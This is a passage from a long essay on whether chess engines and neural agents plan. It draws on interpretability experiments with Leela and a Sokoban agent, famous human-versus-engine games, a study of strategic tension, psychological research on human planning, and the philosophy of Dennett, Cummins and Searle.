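There is therefore good evidence that the Sokoban agent passes the tests of duration and revision, which no experiment has shown a chess network to pass. The evidence on generality is weaker. Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next. Changing the activity that this probe uses altered the agent's action as intended in only 13.2% of cases, even when any of several changes counted as a success, compared with 82.5% for the directions of boxes. Researchers can read and change a route, or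 line of moves, most reliably. They have less evidence that the agent holds an aim independent of the route, such as getting a particular box to a particular target by any available route.

### Finding an aim again at every move

Leela's network keeps none of its internal activity after it returns its probabilities, so each position starts a new calculation. Suppose a researcher removed every trace of the square d5 from the activity while the knight stood on e1, then moved the knight to c2 anyway. The calculation with the knight on c2 would be the same as if the researcher had done nothing. If the network has the same aim at both moves, it must have computed that aim separately each time.

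Taufeeque and colleagues also trained a Sokoban network without memory. A probe could predict its box moves about as well as those of the agent with memory, but its routes were complete at the first step and did not improve at later steps. The network solved 59.4% of medium-difficulty levels, compared with 76.6% for the agent with memory.

The position on the board preserves some information about a player's earlier choices. Suppose White has two equally good plans, each of which takes four moves. After White makes one move of the first plan, that plan needs three more moves and the other still needs four. Even a player who knows nothing of the earlier decision then has a reason to continue with the first plan.

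Leela's network does receive one kind of record, the seven previous positions, and an experiment could show whether it uses them to continue a plan. The experiment needs positions in which a deep search scores two plans almost equally. In one such position, White could bring a knight from c2 to d5 or double rooks on the b-file. White's last four moves took the knight from f3 through e1 to c2 and a rook from a1 through b1 to b3. White could have made the knight moves or the rook moves first, and both orders lead to the same position if Black's replies are the same.

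The experimenter gives the network this position with each of the two histories, using no search, and repeats the test on several hundred similar positions. If the order of the earlier moves makes no difference, the network's aim depends only on the board. If the network favours the knight after recent knight moves and the rooks after recent rook moves, the history helps determine which plan it continues. The network that Ruoss and colleagues trained receives only the current position, so the two orders give it the same input and must lead to the same move.

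A preference for the knight could be a habit of moving the same piece again that the network might have learned from its training games. An experimenter can test for this by looking at moves by other pieces that serve the same plan, such as exchanging a bishop for a Black knight that guards d5. That habit would make the exchange less likely after recent knight moves, while a goal of bringing its own knight to d5 would make it more likely.

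## What games show, in engines and in human players

A researcher can run Leela's network on one position a thousand times, changing a single number each time, whereas a game happens once and the only record is usually a list of moves. People have drawn conclusions about planning from such lists since programs first played in tournaments, often from games the programs lost.

### Attacks beyond the horizon

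To beat engines in the 1990s and early 2000s, strong players blocked the centre with pawns, avoided exchanges and prepared an attack that would win nothing until well beyond the engine's search depth. If a program searched 12 plies and the attack won material on ply 20, the player had about eight plies to prepare before the program could detect the threat. Avoiding exchanges helped because more pieces usually mean more legal moves, and therefore a shallower search in the same time.

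Garry Kasparov used this recipe against the engine X3D Fritz in New York in November 2003, in the third game of a four-game match. By move 12, Kasparov's pawns on b6, c5, d4 and e3 stood directly in front of Black's pawns on b7, c6, d5 and e4, so none of the eight could advance. A trained player knows that White should attack on the queenside, where he has more room, and that Black should advance the f-pawn on the kingside.

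Fritz never advanced its f-pawn from f7. On move 14 it put a bishop on d6, where capturing it would have lost Kasparov his queen, but on the next move it returned the bishop to e7. On move 19 its knight left f6, which freed the f-pawn to move, but a knight blocked the pawn again on move 22. Meanwhile, Kasparov won a pawn, moved his king to safety on a1 and advanced his a-pawn. Fritz's operators resigned on move 45.

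Fritz's moves support the conclusion that both its search and its evaluation undervalued advancing the f-pawn, which is a narrower claim than the usual one that it had no plan. PARADISE did make plans, but without a rule about blocked pawns it would probably have done no better, and neither would a human beginner. The knight's return to f6 is better evidence that Fritz had no plan than its defeat is, because a player aiming to advance the f-pawn would have had a reason to keep the knight out of its way. This evidence isn't conclusive, since people with plans also change their minds.

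Anti-computer play was never very reliable. Kasparov tried unusual openings against Deep Blue in 1997 to take it out of its stored opening moves, but they backfired, partly because they didn't suit his style. Anti-computer play still produced occasional wins. In 2008 Hikaru Nakamura beat the engine Rybka in a three-minute game on the Internet Chess Club by blocking the position and waiting. Rybka was ahead in material and scored its position as better than a draw, so when a draw under the fifty-move rule came near, it made a damaging pawn move to avoid one.

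The recipe no longer works in ordinary play against a leading engine at full strength. Writers on computer chess usually cite Ruslan Ponomariov's victory over Fritz in Bilbao in 2005 as the last human win against a top program at tournament time limits. Jacobs, in *AI has mastered chess, so humans are changing the rules*, puts Stockfish's rating at about 3653, nearly 800 points above Magnus Carlsen's peak. A gap of 800 points predicts that the human would score about one point in 100 games, but this is only a rough guide because engines earn their ratings mostly against other engines. Engines still sometimes report a large advantage in a blocked position where neither side can make progress.

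Engines based on Monte Carlo tree search tend to play slow positions well, but they are more likely to fall into a deep trap, because averaging over many lines can hide the one reply that refutes a move.

Stockfish has become much harder to beat in closed positions, although it still has nowhere to store a goal. It searches deeper than Fritz did and evaluates positions better. The old defeats were therefore evidence of shallow search and poor positional evaluation, and their disappearance is not evidence that engines now form goal-directed plans.

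### Deep Blue's second game

In the second game of the 1997 match, Deep Blue seemed to look far ahead. It played White in a closed position. Kasparov later explained that with Black he had wanted "a closed opening where it would have difficulty finding a plan".

From move 19, Deep Blue, playing White, could have opened the a-file by capturing on b5 with its a4 pawn. It first moved one rook to a3 on move 24 and the other to a1 on move 25, and it captured only on move 36. Berliner thought a master would treat such a file this way, while his three-ply programs would have opened it at once.

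Kasparov, playing Black, expected Deep Blue to move its queen to b6 on move 36 and go after his pawns. That would have let him advance a pawn from e5 and free his pieces. Deep Blue instead exchanged pawns on b5, then put its bishop on e4, directly in front of his e-pawn. Kasparov resigned on move 45.

He did not believe that a program would pass up the pawns to restrict its opponent. He hinted that a person had intervened, comparing the move to the "hand of God" goal that Diego Maradona scored with his hand at the 1986 World Cup. He also asked to see the machine's logs, which IBM later put on the web.

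According to Deep Blue's makers, the machine ranked the queen move first until a deeper search lowered its score. They had programmed it to take extra time when that happened, and with the extra time it found that the pawn exchange scored higher. Hsu has also explained why the machine kept the a-file closed for so long. Joel Benjamin, a grandmaster who helped the team, had complained that earlier versions opened files too soon, so the team added a bonus to the machine's evaluation for rooks on a file that a pawn exchange could open later.

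Kasparov was right that the moves were unusual for a computer, but he wrongly assumed that passing up material must take a different kind of thinking from grabbing it. The search scored both the queen move and the pawn exchange and compared the scores.

The mistake may also have lost Kasparov half a point. Analysts soon found that Black could apparently have drawn the final position by repeated checks. Kasparov had assumed that a machine playing so well would not have allowed this, and he resigned.

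In the first game of Garry Kasparov's 1997 match against Deep Blue, the machine was losing when it made a rook move that seemed to have no purpose. Kasparov and his team concluded that it must have calculated that the alternative led to a forced mate some 20 moves later. Murray Campbell, one of Deep Blue's developers, said years later that a programming fault had made the machine pick a move at random.

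### A buried queen

PYMNTS's *Chess Learns to Live With Its Robot Overlords* (2026) reports that DeepMind described AlphaZero as willing to sacrifice material early for long-term gains. For example, in one of the ten games that DeepMind published in 2017, AlphaZero, playing White against Stockfish, gave up a pawn on move 6 and did not try to win it back. It placed a rook on f6, deep in Black's position, and advanced its h-pawn to h4 on move 31, h5 on move 36 and h6 on move 42.

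On move 44 Stockfish, playing Black, took another pawn with its queen, and a move later the queen retreated to the corner on h8. AlphaZero then gave up a rook for a knight and brought its other rook back to f6. Stockfish's queen was now shut in behind its own pawns and had no safe square. Stockfish eventually gave up the queen for a rook and lost on move 60.

The moves from 31 to 49 look like a single plan to bury Stockfish's queen because of what happened near the end. When White's pawn reached h6, the queen was on e4, in the middle of the board, and it went to h8 only after taking a pawn that Stockfish could have left alone. An observer who stopped at move 42 would more likely have said that White was closing in on Black's king.

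An accurate evaluation also explains the same moves. AlphaZero learned its values from the results of its own games, so it could rate White's position highly even a pawn down if White had usually won from similar positions. Human players knew the pawn sacrifice on move 6 before AlphaZero existed, and they saw it as an opening line that gave White good play, without having a particular finish in mind.

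The newcomer test could separate the two explanations. If fresh copies of AlphaZero also push the h-pawn when given only the positions before moves 36 and 42, the later advances can be explained without anything carried over from move 31. Without such a test, evaluation and search are the better explanation, because AlphaZero certainly had both. "White is closing in on the king" is still a useful summary for people, who cannot do the network's calculations themselves.

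### Tension in 2,400 games

A single game is easy to overinterpret, so it helps to look at many. *AI sustains higher strategic tension than humans in chess* (Cerioli, Lee and Servedio, 2025) compares 1,200 games between grandmasters with 1,200 tournament games between Stockfish and Leela. The journal APS Open Science accepted it in 2026.

Chess players speak of tension when pieces could capture one another but neither side has done so. To measure it, the researchers turned each position into a network whose points are pieces and empty squares. A link means that a piece attacks or defends another, or could capture an enemy piece that moved to an empty square. The tension score is the largest eigenvalue of the network's table of links, which is roughly the factor by which the number of possible routes through the network grows with each extra step.

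If each link counts once, a chain of three pieces, with the middle one linked to both of the others, has a score of √2, or about 1.41. Linking the two outer pieces gives every piece two neighbours, so the number of routes doubles with each step and the score rises to 2. An exchange removes pieces and their links, which usually lowers the score.

Tension rises during the opening, peaks between about ply 30 and ply 60, and then falls. The peak is higher in the human games, which the researchers attribute to grandmasters following memorised opening lines full of mutual threats until about ply 40. After that, the grandmasters exchange pieces and the tension drops quickly, while the engines sustain it for much longer.

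| Players | Share of moves that capture something | Tension after the opening |
|---|---|---|
| Grandmasters | 20.2% | Falls quickly |
| Stockfish and Leela | 13.0% | Falls more slowly |
| Programs that choose legal moves at random | 13.1% | Highest of the three |

High tension alone can't be a sign of planning, because the random programs, which have no purpose, defer opportunities even longer than the engines do. Cerioli and colleagues speculate that the engines' high tension reflects the deferral of immediate opportunities, which leaves options open for later.

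The researchers also argue, conversely, that the rapid fall in tension in real games is "a direct signature of goal-directed strategic thinking". Their control experiment makes this hard to accept. When they ran Stockfish with its old hand-written evaluation and a one-ply search, tension was much lower than in random play and fell after its peak. Such a program captures whatever raises its score, without searching the opponent's reply. If that is enough to produce the signature, the signature shows only that a player prefers some positions to others, as even the programs of the 1950s did.

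In games between copies of Stockfish at fixed depths of up to 50 plies, the total tension over a game rose with search depth. However, depth accounts for only about half of the variation between the averages, and each average comes from just 120 games. Among human players on Lichess, total tension rises almost in a straight line with rating. Players who search deeper can handle a complicated position, so stronger players have less need to simplify it, whether or not they have a plan.

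The two sets of games also differ in ways unrelated to how the players think. In the main comparison, the grandmasters played fast games, while the engines had two hours each plus 12 seconds a move. Slower games between grandmasters had slightly more tension but a similar pattern. Organisers of engine tournaments usually choose the openings, often unbalanced ones.

RedUSERS's *Como piensan el ajedrez las personas y las IA* (2026), a news report on the study, explains the result by saying that people settle on a plan and direct everything towards it, while AI keeps more possibilities open. Cerioli and colleagues measured links between pieces and did not examine what players intended, so the study did not test this explanation, which would fit Bratman's theory. They suggest that people simplify because of limited memory and attention. NBER's *Decision-Making Lessons from Online Chess* supports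 this with evidence that players on Lichess tend to choose simpler moves over equally good but more complex ones. A grandmaster may exchange knights to remove the defender of d5 or to have less to calculate, and the exchange adds the same amount to the capture rate in either case.

Simplifying doesn't explain who wins either. The scores of decisive games begin to separate from those of draws at around ply 30, before tension peaks. Players who already have an advantage then exchange pieces to limit the opponent's chances, as textbooks recommend.

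### What psychologists know about human planning

In work published in 1946, de Groot gave chess players a position and asked them to think aloud while choosing a move. He concluded that strong players build a tree of variations and return to the same moves several times, looking further each time. Programmers later gave engines a similar routine, called iterative deepening, which returns to every move rather than the few a player reconsiders.

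These reports are better evidence than a winner's notes because the players gave them before they moved. They are still incomplete, since nobody can put every thought into words. They also don't show what makes a master better, because according to Kuperwajs and colleagues, de Groot found no difference between the spoken searches of stronger and weaker players. But when he asked players to look at a position and then set it up again from memory, the stronger players put more pieces on the right squares.

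In 1973 William Chase and Herbert Simon asked chess players to reconstruct both real positions and positions with the pieces scrambled. Players reconstructed the real positions better, which suggested that they store familiar groups of pieces as single units, or chunks. Psychologists have argued ever since about whether experts are better mainly because they recognise more patterns or because they search more deeply. *Searching for answers* (Gobet and Waters, 2023) still treats the debate as important.

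In some experiments, researchers tried to disrupt search while leaving pattern recognition intact by making people play under time pressure or count backwards. This harmed experts' play more than novices', which suggests that experts depend on search. Other studies, however, found no difference in search between the two groups. *The cognitive difference between amateur and expert chess players* (Petrova, 2026) describes research in which even novices relied heavily on familiar arrangements of pieces.

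Chess is so complicated that researchers have trouble estimating how far ahead players look. *Expertise increases planning depth in human gameplay* (van Opheusden, Kuperwajs and colleagues, 2023) therefore used a simpler game, in which two players take turns placing pieces on a 4-by-9 board and try to get four in a row. The game has about 1.2 × 10^16 unfinished positions, too many for anyone to work through, but a computer model can imitate the players quite well.

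The model scores a position by adding up features, such as three pieces in a row with a gap, and then searches whichever line currently looks best. Suppose it scores two moves for Black at 3 and 2. It searches the first move and scores White's replies at 3 and 0. White would choose the 0, so the first move is now worth 0 and the model searches the second. White's replies there score 1 and 8, so the second move is worth 1. After examining six positions, the model ranks the second move higher. To imitate human mistakes, it also adds random errors to the scores, leaves out some features and stops searching lines that look bad.

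For each player, the researchers looked for the settings that best predicted the player's moves. The settings for stronger players had deeper searches and fewer overlooked features. SciTechDaily reports that the improvement in planning came from recognising patterns more quickly and accurately, so better pattern recognition may help players search deeper. A player who reliably notices three in a row can discard bad lines sooner and follow good ones further.

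The depth is inferred from moves and depends on the model. A player who searches four plies and overlooks nothing might sometimes make the same moves as one who searches six but overlooks more. With thousands of moves, researchers can tell the two apart if the model is roughly right, but the model would still produce a depth estimate for someone who used an entirely different method.

How far ahead people look also depends on their experience with the game. *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* compares a model of beginners with one based on experienced four-in-a-row players. The model of experienced players expands its search tree 636 times per move, which amounts to looking about five plies ahead. People who have just learned a game seem to look much less far ahead.

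Kuperwajs and colleagues describe tree search as the dominant framework for modelling human planning. It has helped explain when chess players pause to think. Suppose a shallow search picks move A and a deep one picks move B. If the deep search scores A at 0.1 pawns and B at 0.9, the benefit of thinking longer is 0.8 pawns. In more than 12 million Lichess games, players spent more time on positions where this benefit was larger, and the pattern was more pronounced among stronger players.

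This framework covers look-ahead much better than goal-directed plans. A model can predict people's choices even if it discards its search tree after each move, as Stockfish might with its memory wiped. But some findings go beyond look-ahead. In one task, which required accepting large losses to reach larger gains later, people tended to abandon branches that began badly, and they also divided the task into a hierarchy of subtasks. A subtask such as "get the knight to d5" leaves the exact moves undecided, much like one of Bratman's partial plans. Kuperwajs and colleagues also allow that some tasks may need planning without tree search.

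### Does reasoning leave anything to search?

The online essay *Reasoning is not search* makes the stronger claim that people constrain a problem until hardly anything remains to search. It illustrates this with a combination from an online game in which the author, playing Black, was behind in material, short of time and attacking White's king along the g-file.

White's main defence was to check with the queen on h3 and then block the file with a bishop on g3. Only three moves by Black's rook on d5 prevented this, and the author chose the one that sacrificed the rook. Later Black needed a discovered check, in which one piece moves out of the way so that another gives check. White could block most of these by advancing the f-pawn, so Black's other rook captured that pawn first. White's only remaining defence was a rook on f3 protected by the queen, so Black moved a rook to g4, between the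 queen and f3, and mated on the next move.

At each step the author asked what was stopping the attack and looked for a move that dealt with it. This account explicitly describes how an aim affects which moves a player considers, and it explains how a person can play while examining so few positions. De Groot's master looked at 44 positions, while Deep Blue searched tens of billions for a single move.

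A reader objected that alpha-beta also searches little if it tries the right move first. The author replied that people use structure specific to the problem, perhaps structure they have never seen before, and that nothing in existing pruning methods is remotely comparable. The author is right about ordinary alpha-beta, which uses moves' scores in other positions to decide which to search first and which to search less deeply. But Pitrat's program in the 1970s repaired failed plans much as the author did, though it could not invent a new kind of repair.

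The example also contains more search than the author admits. To know that the queen check followed by the bishop move would block the file, Black had to imagine White's queen on h3 and the bishop on g3, which is a short variation. The later constraints also came from imagined replies. The player gave this account months after the game, when they already knew which ideas had worked and may have forgotten the lines that led nowhere.

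So people probably narrow the search a great deal, and they use reasons as well as scores to do it. But in four-in-a-row, the stronger players searched more deeply, so this narrowing doesn't imply that players stop searching as they improve.

Some of those reasons can't be found on the board. The essay mentions the clock, the tournament standings and the opponent's style. Jacobs describes a game from the 2024 Candidates Tournament in which Praggnanandhaa Rameshbabu played a move that engines had long considered inferior. The move took his opponent out of prepared lines, and Praggnanandhaa won. An engine that assumes best play would mark the move as a slight error. Someone who knew only the moves could not tell whether Praggnanandhaa had chosen it on purpose or forgotten the better one.

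### Replacing a player in mid-game

A player's moves are good evidence of the player's limits, but weaker evidence of how the player found a good move. A player who avoids nearly every trap up to 12 plies deep but falls into most deeper ones is probably not looking much further than 12 plies. But if one program stores an aim and another works out the same aim afresh every time, and they always choose the same moves, nobody can tell them apart from their games alone.

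A player who follows a plan can be distinguished from one who chooses each move from the current position alone if their choices sometimes differ, and an experimenter can arrange games in which this is likely. Suppose 200 games have each reached a position with two equally good plans, and White has already begun one of them. In 100 games, chosen at random, the original player continues. In the other 100, a player of equal strength who has seen only the current position takes over. If 80 of the original players continue the plan White had begun and only 55 of the new players do, something other than the position is making the original players more likely to continue it.

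A player may continue a plan just out of taste. Someone who likes knight manoeuvres will start one and go on with it without being committed to anything. The ideal comparison is therefore with the same person looking at the position several months later, with no memory of the game. For an engine, the equivalent is a copy with empty hash tables and extra time. If Stockfish continues its first plan no more often than the copy does, there is no sign of commitment.

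A difference between a person and their later self would show that something lasted, but this could be an aim or a memorised series of moves. Blocking the planned route would help to tell which, as long as the detour is no better than starting the other plan. Only a player who still has the aim would then have a reason to prefer the detour.

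## Arguments over attributing plans to a machine

Opponents and commentators say that an engine is planning something, without waiting for experimental evidence, because the description helps them guess its next moves. Philosophers disagree about whether helping people guess moves makes the description true, and they have used chess computers as an example in this argument for more than fifty years.

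### Three ways to predict a move

In *Intentional Systems* (1971), Dennett asks how someone playing against a chess computer could predict its reply. The player could trace the electrical effects of their own move through the machine until a reply came out, which Dennett calls the physical stance. This would work in principle, but nobody could keep track of all the variables, so people mostly use it for breakdowns, as when they predict that a machine won't answer because it isn't plugged in.

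From the design stance, the opponent ignores the circuits and traces the program's instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. From the intentional stance, the opponent ignores the program too. They decide what the computer's goals are and what it knows about the position, work out the most reasonable move, and expect the computer to play it.

In the example of the rook on a1, a programmer taking the design stance applies minimax to the four scores and gets the move rook to d1. An opponent taking the intentional stance reasons that White wants to keep the rook and can see that Black would recapture, so White won't take the pawn. The opponent's method is quicker and needs no scores, but in a real position it might leave several safe moves to choose from.

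Intentional predictions are also the least reliable. They fail if the machine breaks down or is poorly designed, or if the opponent is wrong about what the machine knows. Berliner's program, which gave up one piece after another to delay the loss of a bishop, would have surprised anyone who expected sensible moves. In such cases, Dennett advises assuming the machine is less rational, and returning to the design stance if the exceptions multiply. An observer who knows that the program stops searching after three plies can predict the sacrifices.

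Dennett adds that the method fails if the observer isn't as good as the computer at finding the best move. No human is now as good as Stockfish, so an observer needs a second engine to find the best move. But anyone can also predict Stockfish's move by running a copy, which will choose the same move if it has the same settings, a single processor thread and a fixed number of positions to search. Dennett thought the best programs of 1971 were already too complex to predict from the design stance, but a person with a copy can let the computer follow the instructions. They learn what the move will be, but not a reason for it that they could use in their own games.

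Dennett thinks it is misplaced to doubt whether a chess computer really has beliefs and desires. He defines an intentional system as one whose behaviour people can explain and predict by ascribing beliefs and desires to it. Someone who prefers to speak of the computer's "information-store and goal-specifications" will arrive at the same predictions. The choice of stance is practical, and the same person can take the intentional stance as the machine's opponent, the design stance when improving it and the physical stance when repairing it.

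This answer only partly settles the question of planning because, as Dennett himself points out, a successful intentional prediction doesn't confirm any particular account of how a system works. If he asked a thousand American mathematicians for seven times five, he would expect more than nine hundred to say 35, but their answers wouldn't show how they multiply. Similarly, an observer who correctly predicts ten attacking moves has not learned whether the engine stored an aim or found each move afresh.

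Dennett later made this distinction more explicit. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a summary of his 1980s work, explains that he made two claims. The first is that beliefs and desires correspond to a real pattern in behaviour, which Dennett considered beyond doubt. The second is that a similar pattern inside the system produces the behavioural pattern, and this might be false even where the first claim is true.

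Philosophers still disagree about what follows when it is useful to describe an AI system as an agent. *Can AI systems have free will?* (2026) argues that if the description is useful, perhaps even indispensable, that is at least good evidence that the system really is an agent. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) treats such descriptions as a practical strategy that implies nothing about a system's real nature. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) denies that measures of goal-directed behaviour can be said to track goals.

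Chess engines and the Sokoban agent show why it helps to keep Dennett's two claims separate. The intentional stance works on both and does not distinguish them. An observer can predict some of Stockfish's moves by saying that it is bringing a knight to d5, and the Sokoban agent's pushes by saying that it is taking a box round a wall. But researchers have found a stored route in the Sokoban agent whose removal disrupts its behaviour, and they have not found one in Stockfish.

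### "It thinks it should get its queen out early"

Dennett's best-known chess example came from a conversation with a programmer, who complained that a rival's program "thinks it should get its queen out early". The remark was useful because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. But Dennett reported that while the program represented many things explicitly, nothing in it meant anything like "I should get my queen out early."

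Cummins (1986), in *Inexplicit Information*, agreed that such descriptions are useful but asked what makes them true. He first set aside a case he found boring, in which a program's code never mentions the queen but contains a rule for deploying the piece with the highest current rating. When the program runs, it constructs the goal of deploying the queen, so the goal is explicitly represented even though a reader of the code couldn't find it there. Cummins was interested in programs that never construct the goal, and he described three ways in which they might still bring the queen out early.

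The tendency may be implicit in the flow of control, the order in which a program carries out its steps. Cummins's simplest example is a fault-finding system that checks a circuit's capacitors only after it has verified the power supply. When it reaches the capacitors, its current state carries the information that the power supply works, though it has not stored a statement saying so. To hold the queen back, a programmer might similarly have a chess program consider its least valuable pieces first and turn to the queen only if no other piece has an acceptable move. But if the program accepts only aggressive moves, which are rare in the opening, it rejects the pawn, knight and bishop moves and gets to the queen too soon.

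Information can also lie partly in the environment. Cummins imagines directions to his house that rely on counting turnings and spotting a parked car. They lead to the right place without stating where it is, but if the car has moved, they may lead to the bus depot. Similarly, a chess program might have such poor tactics for controlling the centre that good opponents can force it to move its queen to save its knights. Cummins writes that the goal of bringing out the queen is then really the opponents' goal.

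A chess program may contain the rule "if it is early in the game, deploy the queen" as an instruction. The programmer believed the rule, but Cummins denies that the program does. The program executes it much as a rubber band executes the rule "if pulled, stretch". To believe something, a system has to represent it, be able to use it as a premise in reasoning and be able to assess it against evidence. The text of the rule may be on the computer's disk, but the software that runs the chess program reads it, not the chess program itself.

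Cummins illustrates the practical difference with household appliance repair. An expert follows the rule "if it doesn't start, check the plug". A beginner believes that an unplugged appliance won't start and has to work out that the plug is worth checking. The expert's rule is faster, but the beginner's belief has more uses. For example, someone who wants to keep an appliance off can use the belief to work out that they should unplug it.

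### "The engine plans a kingside attack"

The same distinctions apply when a commentator says that an engine plans a kingside attack. Suppose four different engines each gather their pieces around Black's castled king and advance the g- and h-pawns.

| Where the attack comes from | How it works | What would remove it |
|---|---|---|
| A represented aim | The program selects "kingside attack" from several plans and uses it to choose moves | Deleting the selected plan while leaving the board and the code alone |
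| The flow of control | The program searches checks more deeply than other moves, so it finds more of the rewards of attacking a king | Searching all moves to the same depth |
| The environment | The program fights for the centre, and opponents who have castled kingside weaken the pawns there in reply | Opponents who castle on the other side |
| An executed rule | The program adds 0.3 to the score for each pawn it advances towards a castled king | Deleting the rule |

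The commentator's sentence predicts moves in all four cases. Only the first engine has a plan it could use to work out other things. If it aims to attack the king, and an attack needs queens on the board, it can conclude that it should avoid exchanging queens, provided it has some means of drawing such conclusions. PARADISE represented its plans in this sense and added steps to them. The fourth engine will push its pawns and exchange queens on the next move if the exchange scores a hundredth of a pawn more, because the bonus for the pawns isn't connected to the reasons for keeping the queen.

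Cummins's conditions for belief don't entirely exclude ordinary engines. Stockfish represents the current position, and its transposition table may record that another position is worth +0.4. The program uses this score in later calculations and replaces it when a deeper search gives a different one. The score is fairly close to a premise that the program can revise in light of evidence. It would be more accurate to say that Stockfish believes a position is good for White than that it believes it should attack the king.

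The weights of Leela's neural network are like executed rules, since the network applies them without representing them. Its activations are temporary representations that it constructs for each position. Researchers found a later rook move in the activations, so that move is explicitly represented in Cummins's sense, though it is a single move rather than an attack. A tendency to attack in closed positions is not explicitly represented if it exists only in the weights.

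Chandler (2000), in *On Being Inexplicit*, reports Jerry Fodor's view that a belief or desire can explain behaviour only if the system represents it explicitly. Chandler disagrees and suggests that the program that brings its queen out early has a tacit desire to do so, because bringing the queen out is a function of its behaviour, in roughly the sense that pumping blood is a function of the heart. This account doesn't fit Cummins's example, in which the programmer was trying to keep the queen at home and the early queen moves were a side effect. The account is also hard to apply to a trained engine. Training favoured whatever won games, so the function of a kingside attack is to help win, and it is doubtful whether attacking is a separate goal even in Chandler's sense.

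### What a plan must predict beyond good moves

An observer can predict much of what a strong engine does by assuming it will play the best move. If that move is part of a kingside attack, the observer predicts it correctly without mentioning an attack. Attributing a plan to the engine is worthwhile only if doing so improves on this simpler prediction.

Suppose one observer uses a rival engine to judge which moves are good, and on that basis gives each move the engine actually plays a probability of 50%. Another observer has the same information but also assumes a kingside attack, and gives each of those moves 60%. Over 20 moves, the second account makes the game more probable by a factor of

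(0.60 / 0.50)^20 ≈ 38

This is a considerable gain if the observer named the attack before the first of the 20 moves. If they picked it after seeing the finished game, from 40 plans that would have seemed equally natural, the gain is cancelled, because dividing their confidence equally among those plans in advance would have lost them a factor of 40.

Even if the observer named the plan in time, its predictions must still be compared with those based on a habit. "This engine likes to push pawns at the enemy king" describes the kind of habit that the 0.3 bonus in the table would produce. If an observer who assumes only that habit also gives the moves a 60% probability, assuming a plan hasn't improved the prediction. Unlike the habit, which applies whenever the pawns can advance, a plan applies to a particular game and should stop affecting the moves once the player gives it up.

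John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, raised a related reservation about Dennett's view in his notes *Dennett's "The Intentional Stance"* (1988), writing that scientists usually want more than predictions. An astronomer could predict the paths of the planets perfectly without knowing about the conservation of energy. McCarthy thought we also want to make general claims, such as that nothing one says will convince a certain person that 2 + 2 = 5. Similarly, a claim about a plan should cover many positions that never arose in the game, and an experimenter can set up some of them to test it.

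Dennett's 1971 paper offers a model for this kind of experiment. A mouse has learned to take exactly four steps and press a bar with its nose to get food. If someone then moves the bar an inch further away, a mouse that had learned only a series of movements would take four steps and jab its nose into the air, but Dennett expects the mouse to take a fifth step.

The equivalent test in chess is to move the target. Suppose White's pieces are ready to attack a king on g8, and the experimenter moves the king to c8 and arranges the pawns around it as if Black had castled there. A program that follows a fixed series of moves will keep pushing its g- and h-pawns even though the king is no longer on that side. A player who aims to attack the king will turn towards the queenside, but so may any good search program, because the best moves are now there. The test can therefore be used to identify memorised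 routines, but not to distinguish a plan from good play.

Changing the position can help narrow down which plan to attribute to an engine. *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025) argues that there are generally many ways to interpret the same system as an agent. For example, "attack the king", "open the h-file" and "gain space on the kingside" may all predict the same five moves in a game. If the king were on c8 instead, only "attack the king" would predict a switch to the queenside.

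A better way to tell planning from good play is to make an irrelevant change to the position. *daniel dennett exceeds his competence* (2007), a blogger's reply to Dennett, points out that if someone adds a meaningless pawn to a chess position, a human player recognises the similarity, while a computer starts its full analysis again. The claim is about how people and computers work, but it can be turned into a prediction about their moves.

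Suppose White can either bring a knight to d5 or attack along the g-file, and a deep search scores the two plans at 0.31 and 0.30. White has started on the knight manoeuvre. An experimenter then adds a White pawn on a4 and a Black pawn on a5, which block each other and play no part in either plan. A check with a second strong engine shows that the two plans are still within a few hundredths of a pawn of each other.

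A person who has decided on d5 has no reason to reconsider and should continue, probably without much extra thought. An alpha-beta engine has to repeat most of its search, because the two pawns change the key of every position in its transposition table. The new scores may be 0.29 for d5 and 0.30 for the g-file, in which case the engine will switch to the g-file. Someone who expects only that the engine will play the best move can't say in advance which plan it will choose, but someone who attributes a plan to it predicts the knight move. If the engine continues with the knight in many such positions, and does so more often than a fresh copy that never saw the original position, then attributing a plan to it improves predictions of its moves.

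The experimenter has to allow for the credit left in the engine's history table after the pawns are added, because it could tilt a close decision towards the knight. Clearing the table would show whether this was the reason. For Leela, the experimenter would also have to add the pawns to the seven earlier positions in its input, because otherwise the input would show them appearing suddenly.

A network can respond similarly to similar positions without keeping anything, so the blogger's contrast is weaker for Leela than for Deep Blue. Networks can also be too sensitive to details. Leela's network ranked a pawn capture above mate in one because of the unrelated pawn on g2. No one seems to have published a measurement of how often engines change plans after an irrelevant change to the board.

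The blogger added that a meaningful pawn may well mislead a person. If we attribute a plan to a player, we can therefore also predict a particular kind of mistake. If the new pawn can advance and drive the knight from d5, players already committed to the manoeuvre should overlook this more often than players new to the position, much as Bratman's filter makes an agent miss opportunities.

*Towards Responsible AI* (2025) treats an agent as committed to a goal if a statistic called the intention quotient stays high from some point onward and drops only when the agent has reached the goal or can no longer reach it. The quotient measures where the agent's chance of success falls between the lowest and highest chances available to it. In chess, suppose White could have an 80% chance of getting a knight to d5 by trying as hard as possible and a 10% chance by trying to avoid it, and White's actual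 moves give a 73% chance. The quotient is then (73 − 10) / (80 − 10) = 90%. The experimenter still has to compare this figure with the one for a fresh copy of the engine.

### Searle and borrowed meanings

The philosopher John Searle thought that no success at predicting or playing could show that a program plans. In The New York Review of Books in 1999, he wrote that Kasparov was consciously studying the board and "planning overall strategy", while Deep Blue was doing nothing of the kind. He argued that Deep Blue manipulated symbols that its programmers used to represent pieces and moves, but had no understanding of what they represented, so the same symbols could have represented dance steps.

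Searle imagines a man who doesn't know chess, locked in a room with a book of instructions. People outside pass in symbols that, unknown to him, describe a chess position. He looks up what to do and passes other symbols back. If the book is good enough, he wins games, and the people outside think he understands chess. He doesn't, so Searle concludes that a computer can't understand chess just by running a program either. This thought experiment, the Chess Room, is a version of his older Chinese Room, in which a man answers questions in Chinese by following instructions without understanding the language.

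The usual reply to Searle is that the man is only one part of the system, so his ignorance doesn't show that the whole system is ignorant. Dennett makes this point about Kasparov in *Higher Games* (MIT Technology Review, 2007): "After all, what do neurons know about chess?" In *Letter to Scientific American about Searle article* (1989), McCarthy considers a man who has memorised the whole book of rules. McCarthy thinks two processes are then running in one body, as when a computer runs one program inside another, and one may know something the other doesn't. This shows that Searle's conclusion doesn't follow, though it doesn't show that the system understands anything.

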